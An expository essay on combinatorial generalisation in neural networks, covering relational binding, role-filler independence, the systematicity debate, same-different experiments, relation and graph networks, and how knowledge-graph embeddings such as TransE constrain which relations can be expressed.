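# Combinatorial generalisation in relational reasoning: general relations, dynamic binding and role-filler independence

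## Objects, relations and the three requirements

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to deal correctly with familiar things in new arrangements. Someone who understands "heavier than" can apply it to two parcels that nobody has ever put side by side. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe it as "constructing new inferences, predictions, and behaviors from known building blocks", and trace the question of how to give machines this ability back to the origins of AI. An older literature in philosophy and psychology calls it systematicity. A program that applies explicit rules to symbols has the ability by construction, since a rule written for any x and y works for every x and y. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and training on examples sets the strengths of those connections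 (the weights). Nobody writes the rule for any x and y, so whether a trained network behaves as if it had one has to be tested.

### A pair of scales

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses a small puzzle to show what relational reasoning involves. When object B is weighed against A on a pair of scales, B's side sinks. When C is weighed against B, C's side sinks. C is never weighed against A, but a reader would expect C's side to sink if it were.

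A, B and C are the objects. An object is any unit that a system represents separately from others, with its own features. It can be a physical thing, a person in a story or a word in a sentence. "Heavier than" is a relation, which means that it holds between two or more objects and is not a feature of any one of them. The weighings still give information about features, because anyone who later learns that B weighs two kilos knows that A weighs less.

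A relation has roles, the places that objects take up in it. "Heavier than" has a role for the heavier thing and a role for the lighter thing, so its arity, the number of its roles, is two; "A divides B from C" has arity three. The object that occupies a role is the role's filler, and a binding is the record of which filler occupies which role. With the heavier thing written first, the two weighings are

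heavier(B, A) and heavier(C, B),

and the reader's conclusion is heavier(C, A). Without the bindings, all that remains of the first weighing is that A, B and a difference in weight were present, which fits either outcome. B also changes places, from the heavier role in one weighing to the lighter role in the other. The inference runs through B, so a system that failed to recognise it as the same object both times could not draw the conclusion.

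In this literature, "binding" can also mean joining features into objects, for example representing a red square and a blue triangle rather than a blue square and a red triangle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses this second sense and defines the binding information in a representation as the information it carries about which objects a scene contains. Greff and colleagues treat both senses as parts of one problem, dynamically combining information distributed across a network. Below, binding always means joining fillers to roles.

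### Two abilities under one name

Greff and colleagues admit that they use "compositionality" without properly defining it, and that neither "systematicity" nor "combinatorial generalisation" is a good substitute. Part of the trouble is that these words cover two abilities. In one of their examples of systematicity, anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". That example concerns the features of a single object, whereas the scales concern several objects and the places they take in a relation.

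Much of the experimental work is about features. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) mentions both abilities but studies the recombination of features. The experimenters reserve a fifth of the possible property combinations for the test and train models on smaller and smaller shares of the rest, so the test objects are new although their individual properties are not. Combinations kept out of training in this way are called held-out combinations. The relational equivalent is a pairing of filler and role, such as A as the heavier thing, that never occurs in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) covers both, with new pairings of colour and shape in single objects and new combinations of objects to the left or right of each other.

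A model's success at recombining features is weak evidence that it can recombine relations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture step by step. The models were best at recombining attributes, worse with counts and worst with spatial relations. Their performance on spatial relations also fell the most as the experimenters withheld more combinations.

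Relations also pose a difficulty that does not depend on the kind of model. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that, without further assumptions, observations of some arrangements of objects do not determine what happens in an unseen arrangement. In their traffic example, no car in the observed scenes answers to more than one signal. A car brakes when its signal shows "walk" to pedestrians or when somebody is crossing in its path, except that one time in five the driver does the opposite. Two possible rules for the signals are "brake if any signal shows walk" and "brake if an odd number of signals show walk". With at most one signal per car, the rules agree perfectly, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But if one car answers to two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule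 and 0.2 under the second. Only the arrangement is new, since the car and the signals are of familiar kinds. A learner that gets the new scene right must therefore rely on something besides those data, namely a preference for one sort of rule over another.

From here on, combinatorial generalisation means this relational ability.

### The argument of 2019

The three requirements come from a short workshop essay by van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber (2019), *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL*. Its topic is agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it, and the proposal is that an agent should assemble such a model on the spot, out of objects. That involves carving raw input into objects, holding several of them in the network at once without mixing them up, and then composing them, which means using them together. The requirements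 belong to composition, and the argument for them begins by granting everything else. Suppose the network already has a set of separate objects in a common format, so that the same features describe every object in the same terms. (Van Steenkiste and colleagues doubt that a plain network would get even this far unaided.)

Some reasoning is then easy to learn, such as comparing sizes when each object is a list of numbers and the third number always gives its size. Because a function that reports which of two lists has the larger third number doesn't depend on which objects they are, by their account it "would almost automatically generalize" to arbitrary pairs.

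More complex relational reasoning does not follow as easily, even with perfect objects, and van Steenkiste and colleagues give two reasons. First, each object has to reach the right argument of the function, meaning the slot that corresponds to its role. This problem hardly shows in the size comparison, because whoever supplies the pair has already decided which object goes where. In the scales puzzle, the reasoner must decide, putting B in the lighter slot for one weighing and the heavier slot for the other, and then picking out C and A as the pair to ask about. Second, relations differ in how they extend to new cases. "Heavier than" carries over from C to B to A, but "next to" does not, so a system that applied one learned pattern everywhere would make mistakes.

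They conclude from these difficulties that a reasoning system needs general relations, dynamic binding and role-filler independence. The inference is informal, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. General relations address the worry about patterns of extension, and dynamic binding addresses the worry about arguments. Role-filler independence follows less directly from either worry, and van Steenkiste and colleagues adopted it from psychology.

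General relations require a single representational form that can accommodate many kinds of relation. A network with unrelated circuits for comparing weights and comparing ages would not meet this requirement. Greff and colleagues (2020) list causal relations ("collides with"), hierarchical ones ("is part of") and comparative ones ("bigger than"), and note that each can include more detail, as in "much bigger than". They recommend encoding relations as learned, flexible representations, perhaps in a common format of their own, so that the system can recognise similar relations and substitute one for another. They leave open whether a relation should have one representation or a separate one for each of its roles.

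Dynamic binding means that a system can assign objects to roles, and undo and change those assignments, while it is running. Van Steenkiste and colleagues call for a system that can combine objects and relations into arbitrary structures, inferring both the structure and its objects at run time. In 2020 this was called variable binding, by analogy with assigning a value to the x in an equation. For example, Mary may love John, John may be taller than Mary, and Mary may have hit John. There are far too many such structures for a network to store in advance, so it has to build the one it needs. Sometimes one structure must fill a role in another, as in "Bob knows that Mary loves John". Greff and colleagues think this is difficult for ordinary networks because the architecture and weights largely determine how information travels through them, and both are fixed by the end of training, before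 the new situation arrives.

Role-filler independence requires that an object's identity not depend on the role it plays. Any object can then take part in any relation, and the meaning of the whole comes from the parts and their arrangement. Suppose a network had one unit for "B as the heavier thing" and a separate unit for "B as the lighter thing". This scheme, with its own unit or direction for every pairing of filler and role, is a conjunctive code. It can record both weighings without error, but it doesn't represent that they have an object in common, so it gives no basis for linking A to C. Roles must also be independent of their fillers, so being the heavier thing has to be the same role whether B or C fills it.

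The 2020 paper keeps separate sections for general relations and variable binding but turns role-filler independence into a condition on both: the system must represent relations separately from objects, and binding must leave each object's representation intact. It also makes a separate topic of inferring the structure, which got half a sentence in 2019. The relation that matters in a scene is not explicit, so the network has to infer it from cues. A pair of scales, for example, is a cue to compare objects by weight and ignore their shape or position. The network also has to revise a bad guess, as readers do with "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb.

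### Systematicity and the jealous lover

This complaint is much older than the essay. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network. They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because any page can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that real speakers can say both because the two sentences have the same parts in a different order. They made the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must also consist of the same parts. They held that connectionist models have no parts of this kind, and concluded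 that the mind is not a connectionist network.

A footnote in the paper gives the example of a network that represents the thought that John loves the girl by switching on three features: John-agent, loves, and the-girl-patient. If "John-agent" is a single indivisible feature, it is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", and a system that can represent John as agent need not be able to represent him as patient. This is a conjunctive code, and the requirement of role-filler independence addresses this objection to it.

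The argument's premise looks safest for human language. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that whether it holds for animals is an empirical question, but they are "prepared to bet" that few animals can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the reverse. They allow for exceptions, such as an animal's response to the shape of a predator, but still regard the general systematicity of animal minds as about as secure as any empirical premise in the field. The conclusion also depends on networks lacking structured representations, and they accept that a network could implement a symbol system at a lower level. This leaves room for the approach of Greff and colleagues, who agree that the missing structure is the problem but want it to come from inside a neural network, through mechanisms that let symbol-like processing emerge. The claim is that the ability to understand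 one sentence is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand its reverse, so a network's success on both sentences after training on both is not evidence for or against it. Tests of systematicity therefore hold one of the sentences out of training.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues take the requirement of role-filler independence from the psychologists Hummel and Holyoak, citing their 2003 article *A Symbolic-Connectionist Theory of Relational Inference and Generalization*. The clearest case for it is an example in their overview from the same year, *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture*, in which John loves Mary, Mary loves Sam, and John is jealous of Sam. If Sally loves Tom and Tom loves Cathy, a reasonable guess is that Sally will be jealous of Cathy. Making that guess requires matching Mary with Tom, because each of them both loves and is loved, even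 though Mary has more in common with Sally.

The reasoner needs bindings because a list of the people who love or are loved does not settle whether John is jealous of Sam or Sam of John. The codes for people and roles must also be independent of each other. If the code for Mary changed with her role, the reasoner would treat the Mary whom John loves and the Mary who loves Sam as two different people, and so would not infer that John is jealous. If the code for loving changed with the lover, the reasoner would have no way to connect Sally's case to John's.

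Hummel and Holyoak built LISA, a computer model of analogy, to meet these requirements, but they acknowledge that one of its layers does not. Each unit in that layer stands for a particular role with a particular filler, which is a conjunctive code. Other layers keep roles and fillers independent, using the same units to represent Tom whether he loves or is loved. A system can therefore contain conjunctive units and still satisfy the requirement, provided that it also represents roles and fillers separately and uses those separate representations in its reasoning. Finding conjunctive units in a trained network does not by itself show that the network lacks role-filler independence.

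### Designed or learned

All three requirements describe what a system has to be able to do, not the mechanism that does it. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) treats the tracking of fillers and roles as one candidate explanation of systematic behaviour. It also considers a rival explanation, in which the structure is spread across a network's activity and need not be in any single vector indexed by role. The protocol lists twelve candidate objects to test for each explanation.

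The three requirements also don't specify where the ability comes from. An engineer can build separate role and filler codes into a model, as Hummel and Holyoak did, or training might produce them in a network that nobody designed for the purpose. Van Steenkiste and colleagues thought objects were unlikely to emerge in ordinary networks and wanted inductive biases, meaning design features that steer learning towards some solutions over others. But that is a prediction about learning, and someone could accept all three requirements and reject it. Greff and colleagues propose building in a mechanism for binding and learning the relations themselves from data. They concede that the large language models of 2020 were evidence that scale alone might be enough, but remain pessimistic about raw perceptual data. Battaglia and colleagues call the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning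 a false one.

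## Why networks do not learn general functions over objects by default

The 2019 argument assumed a network that already represented separate objects in a common format. Van Steenkiste and colleagues doubted that a plain network would develop such representations on its own, for reasons simple enough to work through by hand.

"Plain" here means fully connected, so every number in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training compares the output with the right answer and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

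### Adding objects together

Suppose the input has four numbers, for red, blue, square and triangle, and the code for a scene is the sum of the codes for its objects. A red square and a blue triangle give

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1),

and a red triangle and a blue square give

(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

The two scenes produce identical inputs, so every later layer computes the same thing for both, and adding layers or training longer cannot help. An extra input for each combination, such as "red and square", would separate the scenes. But that is a conjunctive code, and the number of inputs grows with the number of combinations.

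Order disappears in the same way. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1). If the code for a weighing is the sum of the codes for the two objects, "A outweighs B" and "B outweighs A" are both (1, 1). Symmetric relations such as sameness don't depend on order. Two copies of A give (2, 0), which differs from (1, 1), so a network could still learn from the sums whether two objects are the same. Nearly all the experiments below are about sameness, so they test whether a network can learn a function that works for any objects, but provide very little evidence about whether it keeps track of roles.

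### Giving each object its own inputs

The obvious fix is to reserve one block of inputs, or slot, for the heavier object and another for the lighter one. "A outweighs B" becomes (1, 0; 0, 1) and "B outweighs A" becomes (0, 1; 1, 0), which removes the ambiguity. But as van Steenkiste and colleagues point out, objects then no longer share a common format, because different inputs represent the same object depending on which slot it is in.

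The price shows up in training. Write p for the code in slot 1 and q for the code in slot 2. Hidden unit i (a unit between input and output) receives the total

t_i = Σ_j U_ij p_j + Σ_j V_ij q_j + b_i,

where U holds the weights from slot 1 and V the weights from slot 2. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error E changes with that weight. By the chain rule,

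∂E/∂V_ij = (∂E/∂t_i) · q_j.

With one-hot codes, each of ten objects, A to J, is represented by a list of ten numbers with a single 1, and J has its 1 in the tenth place. If no training example puts J in slot 2, then q_10 is 0 in every example and the gradient on V_i,10 is always zero, so a weight that starts at 0.3 stays at 0.3. Examples with J in slot 1 change U_i,10 but not V_i,10. When J first appears in slot 2, it therefore adds an arbitrary number to every hidden unit. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, would pull V_i,10 towards zero, but the network still wouldn't learn anything about J from it.

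So a network can train on many examples with J as the heavier object and learn nothing that carries over to J as the lighter one. Tests of combinatorial generalisation hold out this kind of combination.

### One function for every ordered pair

Suppose a scene has ten objects, each a list of features in the same format, and the task is to say which of any two is bigger. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. A fully connected network has different weights for each object's slot in the input, so what it learns about comparing slot 3 with slot 7 needn't apply to comparing slot 7 with slot 3, or slot 2 with slot 9. A network could instead learn a single function g(u, v) of two objects' features, with one set of weights, and apply it to all 90 pairs. For size, g could compute size(u) − size(v), which is positive when u is bigger.

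Training on any pair now adjusts the weights used for every pair. Each object in the scene is also the first argument in nine pairs and the second argument in nine others, so every object appears in both positions. This fixes the failure in the last calculation, at least for objects in a common format. A one-hot object that never appears in training still has untrained weights in both positions. Graph networks, described in the next section, build on this idea.

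The function g does not determine which arguments a question requires. It returns 90 numbers, including g(A, B) and g(B, A), and a question is usually about one of them. In the scales puzzle, the descriptions of C and A don't include their weights, so g cannot compare their weights directly. The answer depends on the two weighings, and something outside g has to put B in the right place in each.

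### Marcus and the untrained unit

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the problem of untrained weights to make a general argument against neural networks as models of thought. In his 1998 test of the identity relation, the input is a five-digit binary number and the correct output is the same number. The training examples are all even, so the last digit is always 0, and the test numbers are all odd. People copy the odd numbers easily, but an ordinary network doesn't. Its input unit for the last digit is always 0 during training, so the weights from that unit never change, while the output unit for that digit is trained to stay at 0. The examples fit "copy the number" and "copy four digits, then write 0" equally well, and people prefer the first rule for reasons that are not in the data.

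Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the test on a network with one layer of weights. Over 100 runs from random starting weights, it got all 16 even numbers right but only 12 per cent of the odd ones. They then made the network convolutional, so that it applied the same small set of weights at every position, and it scored 100 per cent on both. Marcus had assumed that a network learns its weights independently of one another, and sharing weights across positions removes that independence.

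The convolutional network can compute only functions that the unconstrained one can also compute. It succeeds because its designers restricted it to functions that treat all positions alike, which builds in part of what the test was supposed to measure. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) solves the problem differently, by turning the five digits into one ordinary number. Copying then amounts to fitting a straight line, and odd numbers fall on the same line as even ones. This is consistent with Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, because a single number uses one unit per variable. As *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates the book's claim, networks do not extend a rule freely beyond the trained part of the input space when they use the standard encoding, with many units for each variable.

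Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) prove a similar claim in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*. In their example, AA, GG and LL are good words, and AG, LM and GL are bad. Most people immediately infer that YY is good and YZ is bad. Swapping Y and Z whenever either is the second letter turns YY into YZ, but leaves the training words unchanged because they contain neither letter. If applying this swap to both the training words and the test word never changes an algorithm's rating, then the algorithm must give YY and YZ the same rating after training on these words. Ordinary networks with one-hot letters and random starting weights meet this condition in the sense that the two ratings have the same probability distribution over random starts.

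Brugiapaglia and colleagues checked this with networks of one, two and three hidden layers. They trained each network on the 24 double letters from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated every experiment 40 times. With one-hot codes, the ratings of new words showed no pattern. Random codes in which all 26 letters are at right angles to one another did no better. With a third code, which switches on three of 26 inputs for each letter, the networks partly succeeded, scoring YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY.

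### Equality from ordinary vectors

The main reply to Marcus accepts his result but disputes how widely it applies. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, argue that the problem arises when each input stands for one object or one yes-or-no property. With a property code, a network that is never trained on circles has untrained weights for "circle". If each object is instead represented by a list of arbitrary real numbers, every input is active for every object, so every weight gets trained.

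A network can compute whether two objects are equal with four hidden units. When objects a and b are each a list of two numbers, the units compute ReLU(a₁ − b₁), ReLU(a₂ − b₂), ReLU(b₁ − a₁) and ReLU(b₂ − a₂). Their sum is |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero when the objects are identical and positive otherwise. For a = (2, 5) and b = (2, 3), the sum is 2. The same weights work for any pair of objects. But the weights on a must be the exact opposites of the weights on b, and in a fully connected network only training can make them so.

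The solution's one flaw is that it also accepts some pairs of objects that differ very slightly. This happens with any setting that accepts an object paired with itself, because a network's output changes smoothly with its input. Geiger and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, though these differences can be made as small as one likes.

To test whether training arrives at such a solution, they used training and test sets that shared no objects. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units received pairs of random ten-number vectors, each labelled as identical or different. Half of the pairs were identical. The network beat chance on new vectors almost immediately but needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. It learned faster when a separate round of training beforehand (pretraining) had made the vectors encode several properties. These results come from the best settings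 in a wide search, averaged over 20 runs, so they show what such a network can learn rather than what a typical attempt yields.

In experiments by Marcus and colleagues (1999), seven-month-olds who had listened to sequences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" (ABA), later paid more attention to sequences of new syllables with the other pattern, such as "wo fe fe" (ABB). A network trained on the same material failed. Geiger and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward, on all 380 ABA sequences that 20 items allow, with no examples of wrong sequences. The network produced a vector rather than choosing from a fixed vocabulary, and the item nearest the vector counted as its answer. It learned to follow an unfamiliar first item with a different item and then repeat the first. This took tens of thousands of training examples,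 counting repeats, whereas infants need dozens to hundreds.

The hardest task was deciding whether two pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". For example, (A, A) matches (B, B), and (A, B) matches (C, D). The psychologist David Premack had suggested that this ability might depend on language. A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn the task, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. Geiger and colleagues then used the network from the first experiment three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. The combined network did better than chance with no further training and was almost perfect within 2,000 examples. However, they decided what each copy would compare and wired the copies together by hand, and they acknowledge that they have no account of how a network would come to combine such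 parts itself.

Random vectors worked for Geiger and colleagues but failed in one of Brugiapaglia's conditions. I think the results differ because the new codes overlap with the old ones to different degrees. Brugiapaglia's random letters are exactly orthogonal, so Y and Z lie in directions that the training letters never used, and the code is effectively one-hot. Geiger's vectors have only ten numbers each, and training included a great many of them, so together they cover every direction.

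On this reading Marcus was right about objects whose codes share nothing with earlier ones, and most current networks don't represent objects that way.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, add that how a network is trained matters as well as the code. They call training "rich" when it substantially changes a network's internal representations and "lazy" when it barely does, and changing a single scaling factor moves a network from one to the other. Their theory predicts that a rich network trained on pairs made from five vectors will be about 97 per cent accurate on new vectors, however long the vectors are. For a lazy network, the number of training vectors needed may grow with the square of their length. Simulations matched both predictions. In the rich networks, the weights from the two slots became parallel or exactly opposed,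 much as in the hand-built solution.

Earlier failures only partly fit this picture. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports that plain networks did not generalise identity, that larger hidden layers made no difference, and that built-in comparison units nearly solved the problem from small amounts of data. Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures in that line of work to the input codes. Even so, a built-in comparison clearly lets networks learn from far fewer examples.

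### Same or different in pictures

When the input is an image, the network does not receive a separate vector for each of the two objects, and early results were poor. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine convolutional networks on each of the 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of puzzles drawn with black outlines on white. The networks did worse on every problem about sameness than on the problems about position. On one problem involving mirror images, people find the rule after about six examples, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

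The SVRT problems differ in how they look, so Ricci and colleagues also built PSVRT, a set of images that each show two small bit patterns. The same image can be used to ask whether the patterns are the same or whether they lie side by side rather than one above the other. Each run used 20 million images. The networks learned the position question quickly in every run, but when the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the runs on the sameness question never rose above chance. Making the patterns larger did not hurt learning, even though it greatly increases the number of possible patterns, so the networks were probably not memorising the items. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to subtract one image region from another, with a separate template for each arrangement of the two items, which would be the slot problem again, with image positions as the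 slots.

The same group published a fuller study that year, *Not-So-CLEVR*. According to the summary in *SpatialSim*, relation networks, which apply one function to all pairs of image locations, also struggled, but a network that received each shape separately did better. Sharing a function over pairs of locations doesn't deliver the benefit described above, because a location is not an object.

Other researchers overinterpreted these results as proof that feedforward networks, in which signals only travel from input to output, cannot learn sameness, as *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* recounts. Deeper convolutional networks of the ResNet family later exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the basic SVRT problem, according to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, while the shallower AlexNet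 stayed at chance. Puebla and Bowers (2022) then tested whether the successful networks had learned sameness in general, and found a narrower rule. Networks trained on the basic problem were right about pictures that looked similar to the training images, such as those with regular polygons, but tended to be wrong about pairs of arrows or lines, according to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023).

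*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Trained from scratch on outlined squiggles, the model stayed at chance. The researchers then trained CLIP, which had already learned to match a very large number of images to their captions, on the same squiggles. Without further training on other kinds of picture, it scored 97.7 per cent on handwritten characters, 99.1 on coloured shapes and 96.7 on photographs of objects. When CLIP was instead trained further on photographs, it scored 50.0 per cent on squiggles, which is chance. A model can compare photographs by colour and texture, but it can compare squiggles only by shape. Even among the runs trained on squiggles, one in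 five generalised much less well.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Judging same or different on Puebla and Bowers's images no longer requires a large pretrained model. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used ten kinds of image, the basic SVRT problem and the nine kinds from the 2022 study. Small convolutional networks with ordinary training were at chance on almost all of them. Gupta and colleagues then trained the same networks on the same data by meta-learning. In each step, a copy of the network learns from a few labelled images of one kind and is tested on further images. The procedure then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the copy would have done better. A six-layer network trained this way on nine kinds of image reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the tenth in seven cases out of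 ten. Arrows, lines and scrambled shapes were harder, but the network was consistently above chance on lines, where large ResNets had been guessing.

Tong and Pehlevan returned to PSVRT with a fully connected network, which has no built-in knowledge of images. With rich training, it generalised to new bit patterns after training on a modest number of them, and its accuracy stayed perfect as the images grew. Their patterns sit on a coarse grid, though, so there are fewer arrangements to learn than with free placement, and the number of arrangements had made the task hard for the networks of 2018. On photographs, where "same" meant belonging to the same category, the network did worst with the richest training, perhaps because it overfitted.

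Tests of large models that handle both images and text usually give them a few examples in the prompt and no further training. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) used this method with SVRT problems and found that the models had limited success.

Models from 2026 do much better on a related task. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures that shared a made-up label. Each picture contained three shapes in a pattern such as small, large, small. The models then chose which of two further pictures deserved the label. One had new shapes in the same pattern, and the other had the original shapes in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so 32 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43 per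 cent, so they usually chose the familiar shapes. Prompting them to reason step by step raised these figures to 83 and 100 per cent. With a harder relation, equality of number, GPT-5.4's score fell to 82.5 per cent.

Both pictures are defensible answers to the question, so Minegishi and colleagues treat the score as a measure of preference, not accuracy. Random variation in the colour and size of each shape lowered the scores, especially for small models, even though it didn't change which shapes counted as red or small. With the most variation, the small open model Gemma-4-E4B dropped from about 75 per cent to about 50, while the larger Gemma-4-26B dropped only from about 100 to about 92.

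## How one system can represent many kinds of relation

Sameness is only one relation. Following a family story takes a dozen or more, and the requirement of general relations is that one form fit them all. Designers have three main options. They can give each relation its own learned function, which takes two objects and returns a result. They can use a single function for all relations, which takes the two objects and a vector that represents the relation. Or they can represent a relation with role vectors, such as one for the heavier thing and one for the lighter thing, and multiply each by its filler, as the next section explains.

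### A shared function for every pair

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, turned the idea of one function for all pairs into a component that fits inside other networks, the relation network. Given objects o_1 to o_n, it computes

RN = f( Σ_i,j g(o_i, o_j) ).

Here g is the shared function, and f turns the sum of its outputs into an answer. Both are small fully connected networks.

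So far nothing in g's input specifies whether to compare sizes or positions. Santoro and colleagues therefore add a vector q that encodes the question, so the function becomes g(o_i, o_j, q). The same weights can then compare sizes for one q and positions for another, and return zeros for pairs that don't matter to the question. The researchers tested the network on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions such as whether any rubber thing is as big as the yellow metal cylinder. It answered 95.5 per cent correctly, against 92.6 for people and 68.5 for the best earlier network trained on the same information. But the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so the score is not evidence about combinations held out of training.

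Processing objects in pairs makes chains of relations harder to handle. For text, Santoro and colleagues treat each sentence as an object, so g can combine "B outweighs A" and "C outweighs B" to infer that C outweighs A. But if the story adds "D outweighs C" and the question is about D and A, no pair of sentences is enough to answer it, and f has to infer the answer from the sum of g's outputs. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) gives this restriction to pairs as the reason for stacking several layers, which refine the relational information step by step.

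Graph networks avoid the single sum by keeping a vector for every object and updating it. In one update,

m_ij = f(x_i, x_j, r_ij)

x_i' = g(x_i, Σ_j m_ij),

where x_i is the vector of object i, r_ij is a vector for the relation between i and j, and m_ij is the message that i receives from j. The sum runs over the objects related to i, and f and g are again learned functions, the same for all objects. Battaglia and colleagues explain the scheme with rubber balls joined by springs. Each ball's vector gives its position, velocity and mass, each spring's vector gives its stiffness, f can compute the pull of one spring, and g works out how the ball moves under all of them. A different arrangement of balls and springs needs no new weights.

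The connections, called edges, have a direction, so "B outweighs A" and "A outweighs B" are different edges. The graph therefore records which object is bound to which role, but somebody has to supply the graph unless the network can infer it.

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models follow this pattern, though they differ in how they represent the relation. Gated graph networks learn a separate matrix for each label, so the message is A_label x_j and each relation has its own function. Training on "older than" therefore doesn't improve the "heavier than" matrix, and a label absent from training has no useful matrix. Interaction networks feed x_i, x_j and r_ij into one shared network. If the vector for "much heavier than" lies close to the vector for "heavier than", the shared network will tend to treat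 them alike, which is the benefit that Greff and colleagues wanted from a common format. But the shared network handles a relation vector unlike any in training no better than a plain network handles an unfamiliar letter.

Gilmer and colleagues also identify a mistake in a design from 2015, whose message is the neighbour's vector placed beside the relation's vector. Summing these messages adds up the neighbours and the relations separately, so the pairing between them is lost. If Mary is married to John and taller than Sam, both sums are the same as if she were married to Sam and taller than John. The red square and the blue triangle were ambiguous for the same reason. To avoid this, f has to combine the neighbour with the relation before the sum in some way other than placing them side by side, for instance by multiplying them.

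### What a relation entails

A large enough f can compute any relation that depends on the features of two objects. This leaves open the other concern raised in 2019, that different relations generalise to new cases in different ways.

Much of the difference between relations comes from three properties. A relation is symmetric if r(x, y) implies r(y, x), as with "married to". It is antisymmetric if r(x, y) rules out r(y, x), as with "heavier than". It is transitive if r(x, y) and r(y, z) imply r(x, z). "Heavier than" is transitive and "parent of" is not, although both are antisymmetric. "Next to" is symmetric but not transitive, and "the same age as" is both.

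These properties determine the shape that a set of facts can take. Van Steenkiste and colleagues refer to the structural forms described by the psychologists Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, which include chains, trees, rings and cliques. "Heavier than" puts parcels of different weights in a chain. "Is a kind of" gives a tree, in which cats and dogs are both animals but neither is a kind of the other. "The day after" arranges the days of the week in a ring. "In the same family as" gives cliques, groups in which everyone is related to everyone else.

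How much a learner can infer depends on the form of the relation. If ten parcels form a chain from lightest to heaviest, weighing the nine neighbouring pairs is enough to work out which parcel is heavier in all 45 pairs. But if the learner knows only that nine pairs of parcels stand next to each other, those facts settle just those nine pairs.

### How a format can rule relations out

Some formats build in these properties, which can make some relations impossible to express. The clearest cases come from knowledge graphs, large collections of facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers learn a vector for each entity and relation and use these vectors to predict missing facts.

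In TransE, a model from 2013, a relation is a translation. The fact (h, r, t) holds to the extent that

h + r = t.

Suppose r is "married to", so h + r = t and t + r = h. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and the two spouses must have the same vector. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *RotatE* that this happens with every symmetric relation. Song, Luo and Huang (2021) make the same point in *Rot-Pro* about transitive relations. If a + r = b, b + r = c and a + r = c, then b = c, and again r = 0. Cyclic relations fail too, because seven steps of "the day after" lead back to the same day of the week, so 7r = 0 and r = 0.

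These derivations assume exact equality, but a trained model only has to come close. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2024) describes the looser version as a band, in which the difference between two objects' coordinates must lie between a lower and an upper limit. For example, suppose four parcels are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and "heavier than" holds when the first position exceeds the second by between 1 and 3. All six facts come out right. A fifth parcel at position 4 is heavier than the parcel at 3, which is heavier than the parcel at 0, but the difference between 4 and 0 is outside the band, so a band that fits the known facts can still give the wrong answer about a new object.

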